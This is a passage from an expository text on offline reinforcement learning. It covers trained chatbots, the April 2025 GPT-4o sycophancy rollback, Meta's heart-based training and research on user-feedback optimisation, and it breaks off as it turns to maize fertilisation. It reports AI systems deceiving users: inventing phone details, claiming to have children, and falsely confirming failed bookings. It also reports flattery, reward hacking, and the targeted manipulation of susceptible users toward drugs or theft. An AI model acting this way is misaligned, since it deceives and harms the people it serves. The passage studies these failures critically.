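Oralytics chooses between two actions, so its log contains thousands of examples of each. A chatbot can say almost anything, so any log contains only a tiny share of its possible replies. But transcripts are plentiful, and training on them means people don't have to talk to the chatbot while it is still making basic mistakes.

### A conversation as a decision problem

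The state is everything said so far, plus any background, such as the advertisement that a buyer and a seller are discussing. The action is the chatbot's reply, and the person's answer leads to the next state. The reward depends on what the chatbot is for. It might be the price at the end of a negotiation, the size of a donation, or how cheerful the person sounds.

Researchers can treat either a whole reply or a single word as the action. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, about 10⁴³ ten-word sequences are possible, so a program can't compare them all. Choosing one word at a time reduces the options to 20,000, but a 20-word reply then takes 20 decisions, and the program may have to wait for the person's answer to learn whether they were good. Older systems avoided both problems by choosing from a short list of moves and filling in a template. Levine and colleagues mention early offline work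 of this kind on booking flights and finding restaurants. They also explain that live training is tedious because the program talks mostly nonsense at first, and real people have to answer it.

A program can practise on a simulated user without limit, but it can also learn to exploit the simulator's quirks. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) warn in *CHAI* that such training can produce unintelligible language. One of the older programs in their tests had learned to sell goods by practising on a simulated buyer, with the price as its reward. It got the full asking price from two of five simulated buyers, but closed a deal with the other three only 0, 1 and 11 per cent of the time. Nobody could know in advance which kind of simulated buyer a real buyer would resemble.

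### Forty chatbots and a log of reactions

Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations and put them on a website. Over several months they recorded 14,232 exchanges, each a person's message and a chatbot's reply. They wanted to train the next chatbot offline to check its behaviour before releasing it to the public.

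Few people rate a chatbot's replies, so the researchers looked for signs of enjoyment in what people wrote next. A reply earned reward if the person's next message was positive, if the person typed more or kept talking longer, or if the message contained laughter, measured by counting "ha"s. The chatbot also earned reward for staying close in meaning to what the person had said and for asking questions. Because the researchers calculated these rewards from the text, they could design a new reward after the conversations were over and apply it to the same log.

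They then trained a new chatbot with Q-learning, choosing one word at a time, and penalised it for departing from a pretrained language model. It maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{R}{c}-\log\frac{\pi}{p}\right]$$

where R is the reward, π is the probability that the new policy gives to the words it chose, p is the probability that the pretrained model gives to the same words, and c sets the strength of the penalty. If there is only one choice to make, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by e^(R/c) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

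If c is 1 and a reply with a probability of 10 per cent under the pretrained model, such as a friendly one, earns 2 points more than the alternatives, its probability rises to 45 per cent. A string of nonsense with an original probability of one in a billion stays below one in 40,000 even if its estimated reward is 10 points higher than that of any sensible reply. The penalty therefore limits the damage from a badly overestimated value. This method keeps the policy near a model trained on far more text than the log contains, whereas conservative Q-learning keeps it near the log itself. A similar penalty later became a standard part of training large language models on human preferences.

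Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words. It produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, its language was more normal, and it became polite and cheerful.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the work in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020) with 46,061 exchanges, removing profanities and invalid messages before training. In both studies, paid raters talked to the chatbots and scored them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy. The table shows the average total scores out of 35.

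| Chatbot | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model alone | not given | 16.03 |
| Q-learning without the penalty | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| An existing offline method | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with the penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| A softer form of Q-learning with the penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 |

The penalty made offline learning much better, but people still preferred the pretrained model that had no reinforcement learning. In 2019, the trained chatbots also got no better quality ratings than the pretrained model, though they drew more positive reactions. They had learned to increase the reward, which was a poor measure of conversation quality.

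The biggest gap in 2020 was in diversity, where the pretrained model scored 4.05 and the better of the two penalised chatbots 2.65. Jaques and colleagues suspect the log was so small that the program settled on a few kinds of conversation that had gone well. A chatbot rewarded only for not repeating itself scored 15.48, the highest total for any single reward but no higher than the pretrained model's. The researchers also tried using users' votes on individual replies as a reward. People voted too rarely to provide a good signal, though a company with hundreds of millions of users clicking a thumbs-up button doesn't have that shortage.

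### Known chatbots and unknown people

Computer programs generated all the logged replies in these two studies. Anyone who still has a program can calculate the exact probability it assigned to each word. The programs' only input was the text, so no unrecorded information influenced their replies.

Transcripts of human agents have neither advantage. Suppose that agents on a telephone helpline offer refunds mainly to callers who sound furious, and that the transcripts don't record tone of voice. Furious callers tend to give low satisfaction scores, so a program trained on the transcripts associates refunds with low scores and learns to stop offering them. Anger plays the same role here as severity did in the example of the invented ward. Written chats are safer because the transcript records the messages the agent saw, but it may leave out instructions or a customer file that the agent also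 had.

Known probabilities are also less useful here than in Oralytics. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each word of a 20-word reply, the reply's importance weight is about a million.

### Haggling over a used phone

Verma and colleagues trained CHAI on negotiations between people. The dataset, CraigslistBargain, contains 6,682 real advertisements, and for each one, paid workers played the buyer and the seller. CHAI plays the seller. It earns up to 10 points, in proportion to the sale price as a share of the asking price, and loses 20 if the negotiation ends in a rejection.

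CHAI first fine-tunes a language model, GPT-2, on the transcripts. For each turn, GPT-2 generates five replies, and the program combines them with five possible prices. A separate network estimates the Q-value of each of the 25 combinations, and the program picks one at random, favouring those with high values. During training, CHAI also searches for the best next action only among the replies GPT-2 generates, so an overestimated value for a strange sentence can't distort the values of earlier turns.

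The language model serves the same purpose as the estimated logging policy in SPIBB. Counting recorded actions wouldn't work here because hardly any two conversations contain exactly the same words, but a language model can give a sensible probability even to replies that don't appear in the recorded conversations.

Against five simulated buyers, the best version of CHAI closed 88.7 per cent of its deals and earned an average of 67 per cent of the asking price, counting failed deals as zero. The same language model without Q-values closed 32.9 per cent of its deals and earned an average of 21 per cent of the asking price. The strongest older program earned almost as much as CHAI (66 per cent), but its designers had to write categories and rules for this task. Adding the penalty from conservative Q-learning made little difference to CHAI's earnings, perhaps because the language model already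 kept CHAI's replies close to normal.

Sixteen people then negotiated with CHAI and two other programs. They found CHAI a more natural negotiator than the language model alone, rating it 15.84 out of 20 for qualities such as fluency and coherence, compared with 12.84. The evidence that CHAI gets better prices, however, comes from the simulated buyers.

In one of these conversations, CHAI was selling a phone and told the buyer that it came with a charger, had been used by the seller for only a month, and was bought new from an Apple store. The advertisement mentioned none of this. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not encourage CHAI to be truthful. A human seller who wrote such things in the training data may have been describing a real phone or inventing details for an imaginary one. CHAI has no phone, so it would make false statements even if it copied an honest seller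 perfectly.

### Learning word by word

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted implicit Q-learning to individual words. They first fine-tune a language model to imitate the log. Other networks estimate Q, the value of adding a particular word, and V, the value of the text so far. When the chatbot writes, it combines them:

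$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto\hat\pi_{\text{log}}(a\mid h)\,e^{\beta\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}$$

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the next word, and β sets how strongly the values count. A word becomes more likely if its expected result is better than usual. Training also includes a small amount of conservative Q-learning, because an imitation model gives some probability even to very unlikely words, and the value estimates for those words can be badly wrong.

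The main dialogue test is a game in which the chatbot asks questions about a hidden picture. It loses a point for each turn until another program can identify the picture from the conversation. On this task the offline reinforcement learning method scored −5.21 and plain imitation −5.25, a difference within the margin of error. The people in the recorded conversations already played the game well, so there was little to improve.

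The result changed when Snell and colleagues added a penalty of 2 points each time the other player answered "yes" or "no", as many of the recorded questions invite them to do. Imitation now scored −10.85, imitation of only the best conversations −7.48, and the new method −5.57. The penalised method of Jaques and colleagues scored −10.05, only slightly better than imitation. A well-tuned version of CHAI did about as well as the new method but took more than twice as long to reply.

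This result shows that offline learning can find behaviour that is uncommon in the log. It also shows that a program learns from its reward exactly as specified. Snell and colleagues tested the same chatbot with a broader penalty that also covered answers such as "no it isn't" and "I can't tell", and its score fell to −8.24. A chatbot trained with the broader penalty scored −6.57, so the first one had partly learned to avoid two particular words instead of uninformative answers.

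The researchers also trained models on 4 million Reddit comments. One model learned from both toxic and harmless comments, with a reward for passing a toxicity filter, and the filter flagged none of the comments it produced. A model that imitated only harmless comments still produced some that the filter flagged. Another model, rewarded for upvotes, scored close to the maximum on predicted upvotes, but its toxicity score was −5, worse than the −3.5 of a model that simply imitated Reddit comments. Most of these scores came from automatic scoring systems, which a trained model can learn to exploit, so they are weaker evidence than a test with readers.

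### Judging replies that are not in the log

Evaluating a new chatbot from transcripts is difficult because they rarely contain the reply it would give and never contain the conversation that would have followed. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods for dealing with this problem. It used MultiWOZ, a set of 10,438 conversations in which one person looks for things like a hotel or a restaurant and another plays the booking system.

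One common score, BLEU, measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the recorded one, so a good answer in different words can score poorly. To compute the standard success score, researchers insert the new system's replies between the user's lines from a recorded conversation, then check whether the system provided everything the user asked for. But the user was replying to the human operator, not the new system. If the operator asked which part of town the user preferred, the user's next line might be "the centre", even if the new system has just asked about price.

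Lubis and colleagues proposed a form of fitted Q-evaluation called an offline critic. It keeps the recorded conversation up to a certain turn, takes only the next reply from the new system, and predicts whether the conversation will end in success, so the new reply always follows a real context. They compared the critic's scores with results from a simulated user and from 400 conversations per system in which paid users said whether they had achieved their goal.

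| System | Standard success score | Offline critic | Success with simulated user | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 67.2% | 52.45 | 83.3% | 90.75% |
| LAVA+PLAS | 73.4% | 51.76 | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| LAVA_kl | 94.8% | 48.95 | 40.0% | 63.25% |
| HDSA | 74.5% | 49.00 | 25.9% | 55.25% |

LAVA_kl was trained with the standard score as its reward. It scored higher than the human operators, who got 82.3 per cent, but failed more than a third of the real users. AuGPT had the lowest standard score but performed by far the best with real users.

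Across the four systems, the correlation with human-judged success was −0.460 for the standard score, 0.343 for BLEU and 0.755 for the critic. Lubis and colleagues call the critic's correlation strong, but with only four systems, a score unrelated to success would reach 0.755 about one time in eight. The critic's scores for the systems also differ by fewer than 4 points, while the systems' success rates with people differ by more than 35. The critic may help to rank systems, but a company can't use it to estimate how many customers a new chatbot will fail.

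The simulated user had a correlation of 0.991. This doesn't contradict the warning about training on simulators, because none of the systems had been trained on this one, and booking a hotel is a simple task with a checkable result. A simulator can be useful for testing a system that has had no chance to learn to exploit it.

### Two opposite rankings at Google

The strongest evidence that offline training can improve a chatbot comes from a randomised test on users of the Google Assistant. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to plan conversations about animals. The program builds each reply from one or more pieces of content, such as a fact, a sound or a quiz question, choosing each from up to 30 candidates that other software supplies. This keeps the number of actions manageable and limits the chatbot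 to prepared kinds of content.

The log contained about 20,000 conversations between a dozen paid evaluators and an earlier version of the chatbot. The evaluators rated every candidate reply from −3 to 7, including those the chatbot hadn't chosen. Logs usually lack information about unchosen replies, and these ratings provide some of it by showing how good those replies seemed to the evaluators. They can't show how the conversation would have continued, though. The reinforcement learning used only the ratings of chosen replies.

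Here the researchers knew the logging policy, but it was too predictable for importance weighting, so they used an evaluation method that doesn't need the policy's probabilities. They also had evaluators hold 200 new conversations with each version of the program. In December 2021 and January 2022, they randomly assigned a small share of real users to the new versions or the existing chatbot.

The table shows the results for the versions that the evaluators liked least and most. The changes are relative to the existing chatbot.

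| | Evaluators' lowest-rated version | Evaluators' highest-rated version |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' average score | 5.17 | 6.53 |
| Length of real users' conversations | +30% | −0.7% |
| Cooperative answers to the chatbot's questions | +8% | −8% |
| Uncooperative answers | +112% | +41% |
| Thanks and praise | +32% | −6% |
| Complaints, such as "stop" or "shut up" | −18% | +27% |

The version that evaluators rated worst did best with real users, and Google adopted it. Cohen and colleagues point out that the evaluators' scores varied a lot, but with 200 conversations each, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 1.36 points. They also suggest, more convincingly, that evaluators judge each reply by itself and keep talking even when a conversation gets awkward. The version that evaluators rated highest was trained with a discount factor of 0.8, so a reward five choices ahead counted for 33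 per cent of its value. The version that users preferred had a factor of 0.95, so the same reward counted for 77 per cent. This version ended more turns with a question and suggested a new animal more often, which gave people more chances to say no but also kept them interested.

The estimates from old records didn't rank the winner first either. They placed it slightly below a comparable program trained without reinforcement learning, and below another new version that later received 20 per cent less praise than the existing chatbot.

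Longer conversations are not always better, since a person who wants to know what a lion sounds like may not want a quiz. Users thanked the chatbot more and complained less, which suggests that they enjoyed it more, although such explicit comments were rare. The risks were low here, but the same approach could be harmful in a chatbot that gives medical or financial advice, where keeping someone talking is a poor goal.

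### Rewriting conversations in hindsight

Some tasks are so hard that even logs of human conversations contain few successes. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) used two logs in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. One has 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. The other has 1,053 conversations in which one person supports another through a distressing problem. The researchers don't know the policy that produced either log.

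Hong and colleagues reasoned that it's easier to spot a mistake after seeing its result. In their method, a large language model reads a finished conversation, finds a weak reply and suggests a better one. Another model, fine-tuned on the original conversations, simulates how the rest would have gone. A language model then estimates the reward for the new ending. The researchers enlarged the dataset to five times its original size in this way and trained a chatbot on it using Snell and colleagues' method.

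The new endings are guesses about how people would react, so this method reintroduces a simulated user into offline learning. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary language models imagine people who are too agreeable, which would make almost any argument look persuasive. They therefore trained the model that imagines the reactions on real conversations, and sometimes used a second version trained only on the least successful quarter of them. That should help, but the log contains no reactions to arguments that nobody tried, so guesses about those can't be checked against it.

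In 400 conversations with simulated donors, the chatbot raised an average of $0.85, compared with $0.64 for a chatbot trained entirely on invented conversations and $0.40 for one that used a larger language model with careful instructions. With 15 real people, the averages were $0.57, $0.52 and $0.51, in the same order. Each chatbot had at most 45 conversations with real people, which gives the $0.57 average a standard error of about $0.11, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Hong and colleagues think the difference was larger in simulation because half of the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical. Another possible reason is that the chatbot was better at persuading language models than people.

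In one example from Hong and colleagues, the chatbot tells a parent who is short of time that it has children of its own and that it hurts to see them suffer. They present the conversation as a successful use of an emotional appeal. They do warn that very persuasive systems could do harm, but the reward depends only on the donation, so a lie and an honest argument that bring in the same amount earn the same reward.

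### Questions from the Supreme Court

In *Reward-on-the-Line*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on oral arguments from 1,608 US Supreme Court cases, averaging nearly 200 turns each. The chatbot plays a justice questioning the lawyers. A question earns reward if it is similar in meaning to the final decision, the laws cited and the main subject of the case. It also earns reward if the lawyer's answer has a strong emotional tone and if the justice's next question stays on the subject.

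The transcripts cover different areas of law, and a program trained on criminal cases may do badly on immigration. Lin and colleagues train several Q-networks and measure how often the networks prefer the same question, first in the area they learned from and then in a new one. They fit a line with slope k and intercept b to these agreement rates. Then they multiply every training reward by k, add b to the last reward in each conversation, and train again.

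It is hard to see why this would help. They used no discount, so a conversation with a total reward of R now has a total of kR + b. If k is positive, the best policy stays the same. The change could affect how smoothly the training goes, but it adds no information about immigration law.

The reported improvement is also uneven. The chatbot's top-ranked question scored 0.75 for similarity to the real justice's, compared with 0.73 for the best alternatives. A language model used as an evaluator rated the chatbot's questions more relevant to the outcome than those of all four rivals, but on style the chatbot lost to two of them more often than it won. Lin and colleagues also list the final ruling in the case background, which is part of the state. The chatbot may therefore have had access to the result of the case when choosing its questions, which no justice has.

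No lawyer talked to the chatbot. A test that rewards similarity to what the justice said can measure how well the chatbot imitates the justice, but it would count a better question as a mistake. The transcripts contain only what the justices said aloud, so they leave out the written arguments the justices had read and their unstated reasons for asking.

### Away from human transcripts

Recent work on large language models uses simpler offline methods, and often no human conversations. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains a model to imitate logged conversations, with each one weighted according to its reward. If the weights are the rewards themselves, a conversation with a reward of 0.8 counts four times as much as one with 0.2. Like behavioural cloning, the method needs no Q-values. The paper reports large gains on tasks where a model can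 either answer a question or ask for clarification. It also calls the quality of the log critical, but its own log consists of conversations that a language model simulated at different levels of randomness. These conversations have good variety and a known logging policy, but they provide no evidence of how people would have reacted.

Other researchers train models on new conversations instead of a fixed log. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) splits a question into pieces, reveals one per turn, and sometimes withholds one so that the right response is to decline to answer. The model learns from conversations it takes part in during training, because a fixed transcript can't show it the consequences of its own earlier replies. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a model learns social skills by playing every participant in a conversation and receiving a reward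 based on how the conversation ends.

Simulation works well when a question is split into pieces, since the simulated user only has to reveal the next piece and a program can check the final answer. It is less suited to teaching social skills, because a model that practises on copies of itself may learn what persuades or comforts a language model, and only people's responses can show whether the same things work on them.

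*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a middle course, in which developers train a model on a batch of logged conversations, release it, and use its conversations as the next batch. Each log then comes from a known model, and users' reactions can correct the overrating of a reply in the previous round. The drawback is that users have to talk to every intermediate version, including any that learned bad behavior from the previous batch.

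## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: training on users' ratings

A company that trains a chatbot on its own conversations has plenty of data, but the data differs from a hospital's. In a dosing log, a doctor chose each dose and was responsible for it, so the recorded actions reflect the doctor's judgement. In a log of rated chatbot replies, a program chose each reply, and the user may have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which supplies only a reward.

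Staying near the log is therefore much less of a safeguard. SPIBB falls back on recorded decisions because competent people made them, but no responsible person approved the chatbot's replies. Pessimism about rare actions doesn't help either. If millions of people reward flattery, flattering replies are common in the log, and their high estimated value accurately reflects users' ratings but not the quality of the replies.

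### The update and the rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on good answers. Then the model writes replies to many prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

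OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised everything. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found more worrying behaviour, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The general term for this behaviour is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need an honest answer.

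Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

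A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings signal scores the flattering reply 3 points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the ratings signal 20 per cent, the frank reply wins 0.8 to 0.6. If the weights are 70 and 30 per cent, the flattering reply wins 0.9 to 0.7.

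### Why the checks missed it

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the test users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

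The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

The A/B test was badly suited to finding the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which were largely what the training had rewarded. The evaluation in the simulated insulin trial also shared the flaw in its training data. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

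OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over behaviour problems even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. These are large reductions, but a model trained this way may also learn forms of flattery that the scorer misses.

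OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, its full training method or a test of each change by itself, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The case therefore provides evidence about the quality of logged feedback but little about any particular offline algorithm. The ratings may not have caused all of the flattery. The version that OpenAI restored came from late March, and chief executive Sam Altman said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic.

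### Training on hearts

Meta published much more detail about a similar experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers trained a model on a million logged replies to predict which ones would receive a heart. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

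| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight, it sometimes did so repeatedly to a person who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

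About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28 per cent increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The training depended on the reactions of a small minority, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. The prediction model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

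However, it predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes. Unlike the researchers in most of the medical studies, Han and colleagues could predict the reward well, but the reward was a poor measure of how good the replies were.

### Simulated users who are easy to influence

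Ratings can reward much worse behaviour than saying goodbye too often, which is harmless. Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, a chatbot talked to the simulated users, another model generated the users' ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Each round was therefore a small offline learning problem with a new log of conversations.

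The chatbot was initially a safety-trained model that behaved well in nearly all the situations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their trip was booked, because they couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged people who wanted approval for using drugs or stealing.

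In those first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then ran the therapy conversations with only 2 per cent of users doing so, and the descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users and gave appropriate advice to the rest. This also happened when the descriptions did not call them gullible. Treating the two groups differently earns the most reward and raises average ratings, so the change would look like an improvement in an A/B test like OpenAI's.

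Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed in standard safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set. This improved scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity but hardly reduced the harm in the therapy conversations. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to discouraging people from travelling, for instance by mentioning bad weather, and the filter often missed this. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

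Public sycophancy tests often failed to detect the harmful models, even those trained without the safety data. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the therapy chatbot scored the same after training as before. Such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

The users were simulated, and the 2 per cent is a setting in the simulation, not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four tasks was unrealistic. Their results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it. OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that GPT-4o singled people out in this way.

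They also point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It may know a great deal about a user from the conversation or from stored memories. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question, without further training, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models.

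### Bigger models and old logs

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of these tasks with 11 models and made half of the simulated users susceptible. Larger models were less likely to exploit the susceptible users in the therapy task, but more likely to exploit them when giving advice as a general assistant or answering political questions. Further tests suggested that larger models respond better to explicit warnings, such as being told to act as a therapist, but can also better detect from a user's writing style that they want approval. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the biggest commercial systems.

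Safety training protected the models that resisted. Two models of about 7 billion parameters that lacked this training were roughly as harmful in the therapy task as the smallest chatbots. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that their training method reinforces only replies that the model writes fairly often, and a safety-trained model rarely writes harmful ones. Williams and colleagues selected the 10 best and 10 worst conversations out of 160, so one unusual harmful reply with a high rating could have a large effect.

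Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that training on other data bypasses this protection. That is a concern for offline learning because an old log can contain highly rated replies that the new model would never have written.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Users may like agreement less than these simulations suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three sets of human preferences between chatbot replies, and separated deserved agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. In Chatbot Arena, where the public votes, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, and the rest were ties. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where agreeing was appropriate.

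When a user made an invalid moral claim, though, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, raters favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. The two datasets contain different conversations, so the gap may not be due only to the difference between users and annotators. Paid raters can also prefer agreement. In a third dataset, from crowdworkers, that preference was slightly stronger overall than in Chatbot Arena.

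Training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that, to a first approximation, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than the others. For a simple case in which all agreeing replies earn Δ more than the rest, the penalty that Jaques and colleagues used to keep a chatbot near its original model gives

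$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/c}$$

where p is the share of agreeing replies before training, p′ is the share afterwards, and c is the strength of the penalty. Leaving out ties, Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply 59 per cent of the time. Under the usual model for turning such choices into rewards, this makes Δ about 0.36. If c is 0.2 and the chatbot originally agrees half the time, it will agree 86 per cent of the time after training.

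Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. A company would still need a way to recognise when agreement is undeserved.

Sycophancy can also arise before a model is trained on people's preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. Before preference training, the models were already at least 92 per cent as sycophantic as they were afterwards. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A company that stopped using ratings would therefore probably still have a somewhat sycophantic chatbot. But an existing tendency can't explain why GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic with one update, and the models in the study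 were not trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product.

### What users know

There are still good reasons to use ratings, which cost almost nothing and cover subjects for which no company could hire enough experts. Users also know things annotators don't, such as whether the code ran or the letter they had to send sounded right to them. Han and colleagues argue that trained annotators follow rules that may not match what ordinary users want, and Google's evaluators did misjudge what users of its animal chatbot would like.

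Users can also explain what is wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for learning from the comments people write during a conversation, and reports improvements on reasoning and other tasks. Users' complaints about GPT-4o exposed within days what OpenAI's formal tests had missed. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean something went wrong. A company could have experts review the replies that get a thumbs-down without treating every thumbs-up as proof of a good reply.

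The usefulness of a rating may also depend on when the user gives it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, or in which people handed over personal decisions, received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that went against their own values. Many of the users who had acted this way expressed regret. People who leave ratings are not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. But the pattern suggests that ratings are most informative once people have seen the consequences, which in many cases happens after the conversation has ended.

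OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That is harder to measure. Han and colleagues warn that it can be hard to predict from a chatbot's replies whether users will keep coming back, and doing so doesn't prove that they benefit. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more.

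## Nitrogen and water for maize: simulators, guides and farm records

A maize field produces one harvest a year, so researchers who train programs to fertilise and irrigate maize have mostly used simulated fields, where a season takes less than a second.

### How much, and when

Maize needs nitrogen, but heavy rain can wash nitrate out of the soil before the roots take it up. This loss, known as leaching, wastes fertiliser and pollutes rivers and lakes. A farmer has to choose the amount and the date without knowing how much rain will follow, and the same weather never comes again. For each day t, the reward in the best-known maize studies has roughly this form:

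$$r_t=w_1Y_t-w_2N_t-w_3W_t-w_4L_t$$

Y is the yield, which is zero until harvest, N is the nitrogen applied, W is the irrigation water, and L is the nitrate leached. The weights w can be prices, or the researchers can raise w₄ to make pollution count for more.

Each extra kilogram of nitrogen adds less yield than the one before. Arya and Lin (2025), in *Nonlinear Model-Based Sequential Decision-Making in Agriculture*, use several standard curves for this, including one in which x kilograms of nitrogen add A(1 − e^(−bx)) to the yield. If maize sells for p_y per kilogram and nitrogen costs p_x, the most profitable amount is

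$$x^*=\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p_y\,A\,b}{p_x}$$

Suppose nitrogen can add at most 6,000 kg of maize per hectare, b is 0.02, and, per kilogram, maize sells for $0.158 and nitrogen costs $0.79. The most profitable amount of nitrogen is then 159 kg per hectare. Applying 40 kg more reduces profit by only about $10 per hectare, so a farmer worried about a poor harvest has little reason to apply less.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect in farm records. If yields vary by about a tonne from field to field for other reasons, an analyst would need around 4,000 fields at each rate to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

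### A season that repeats 1,200 times

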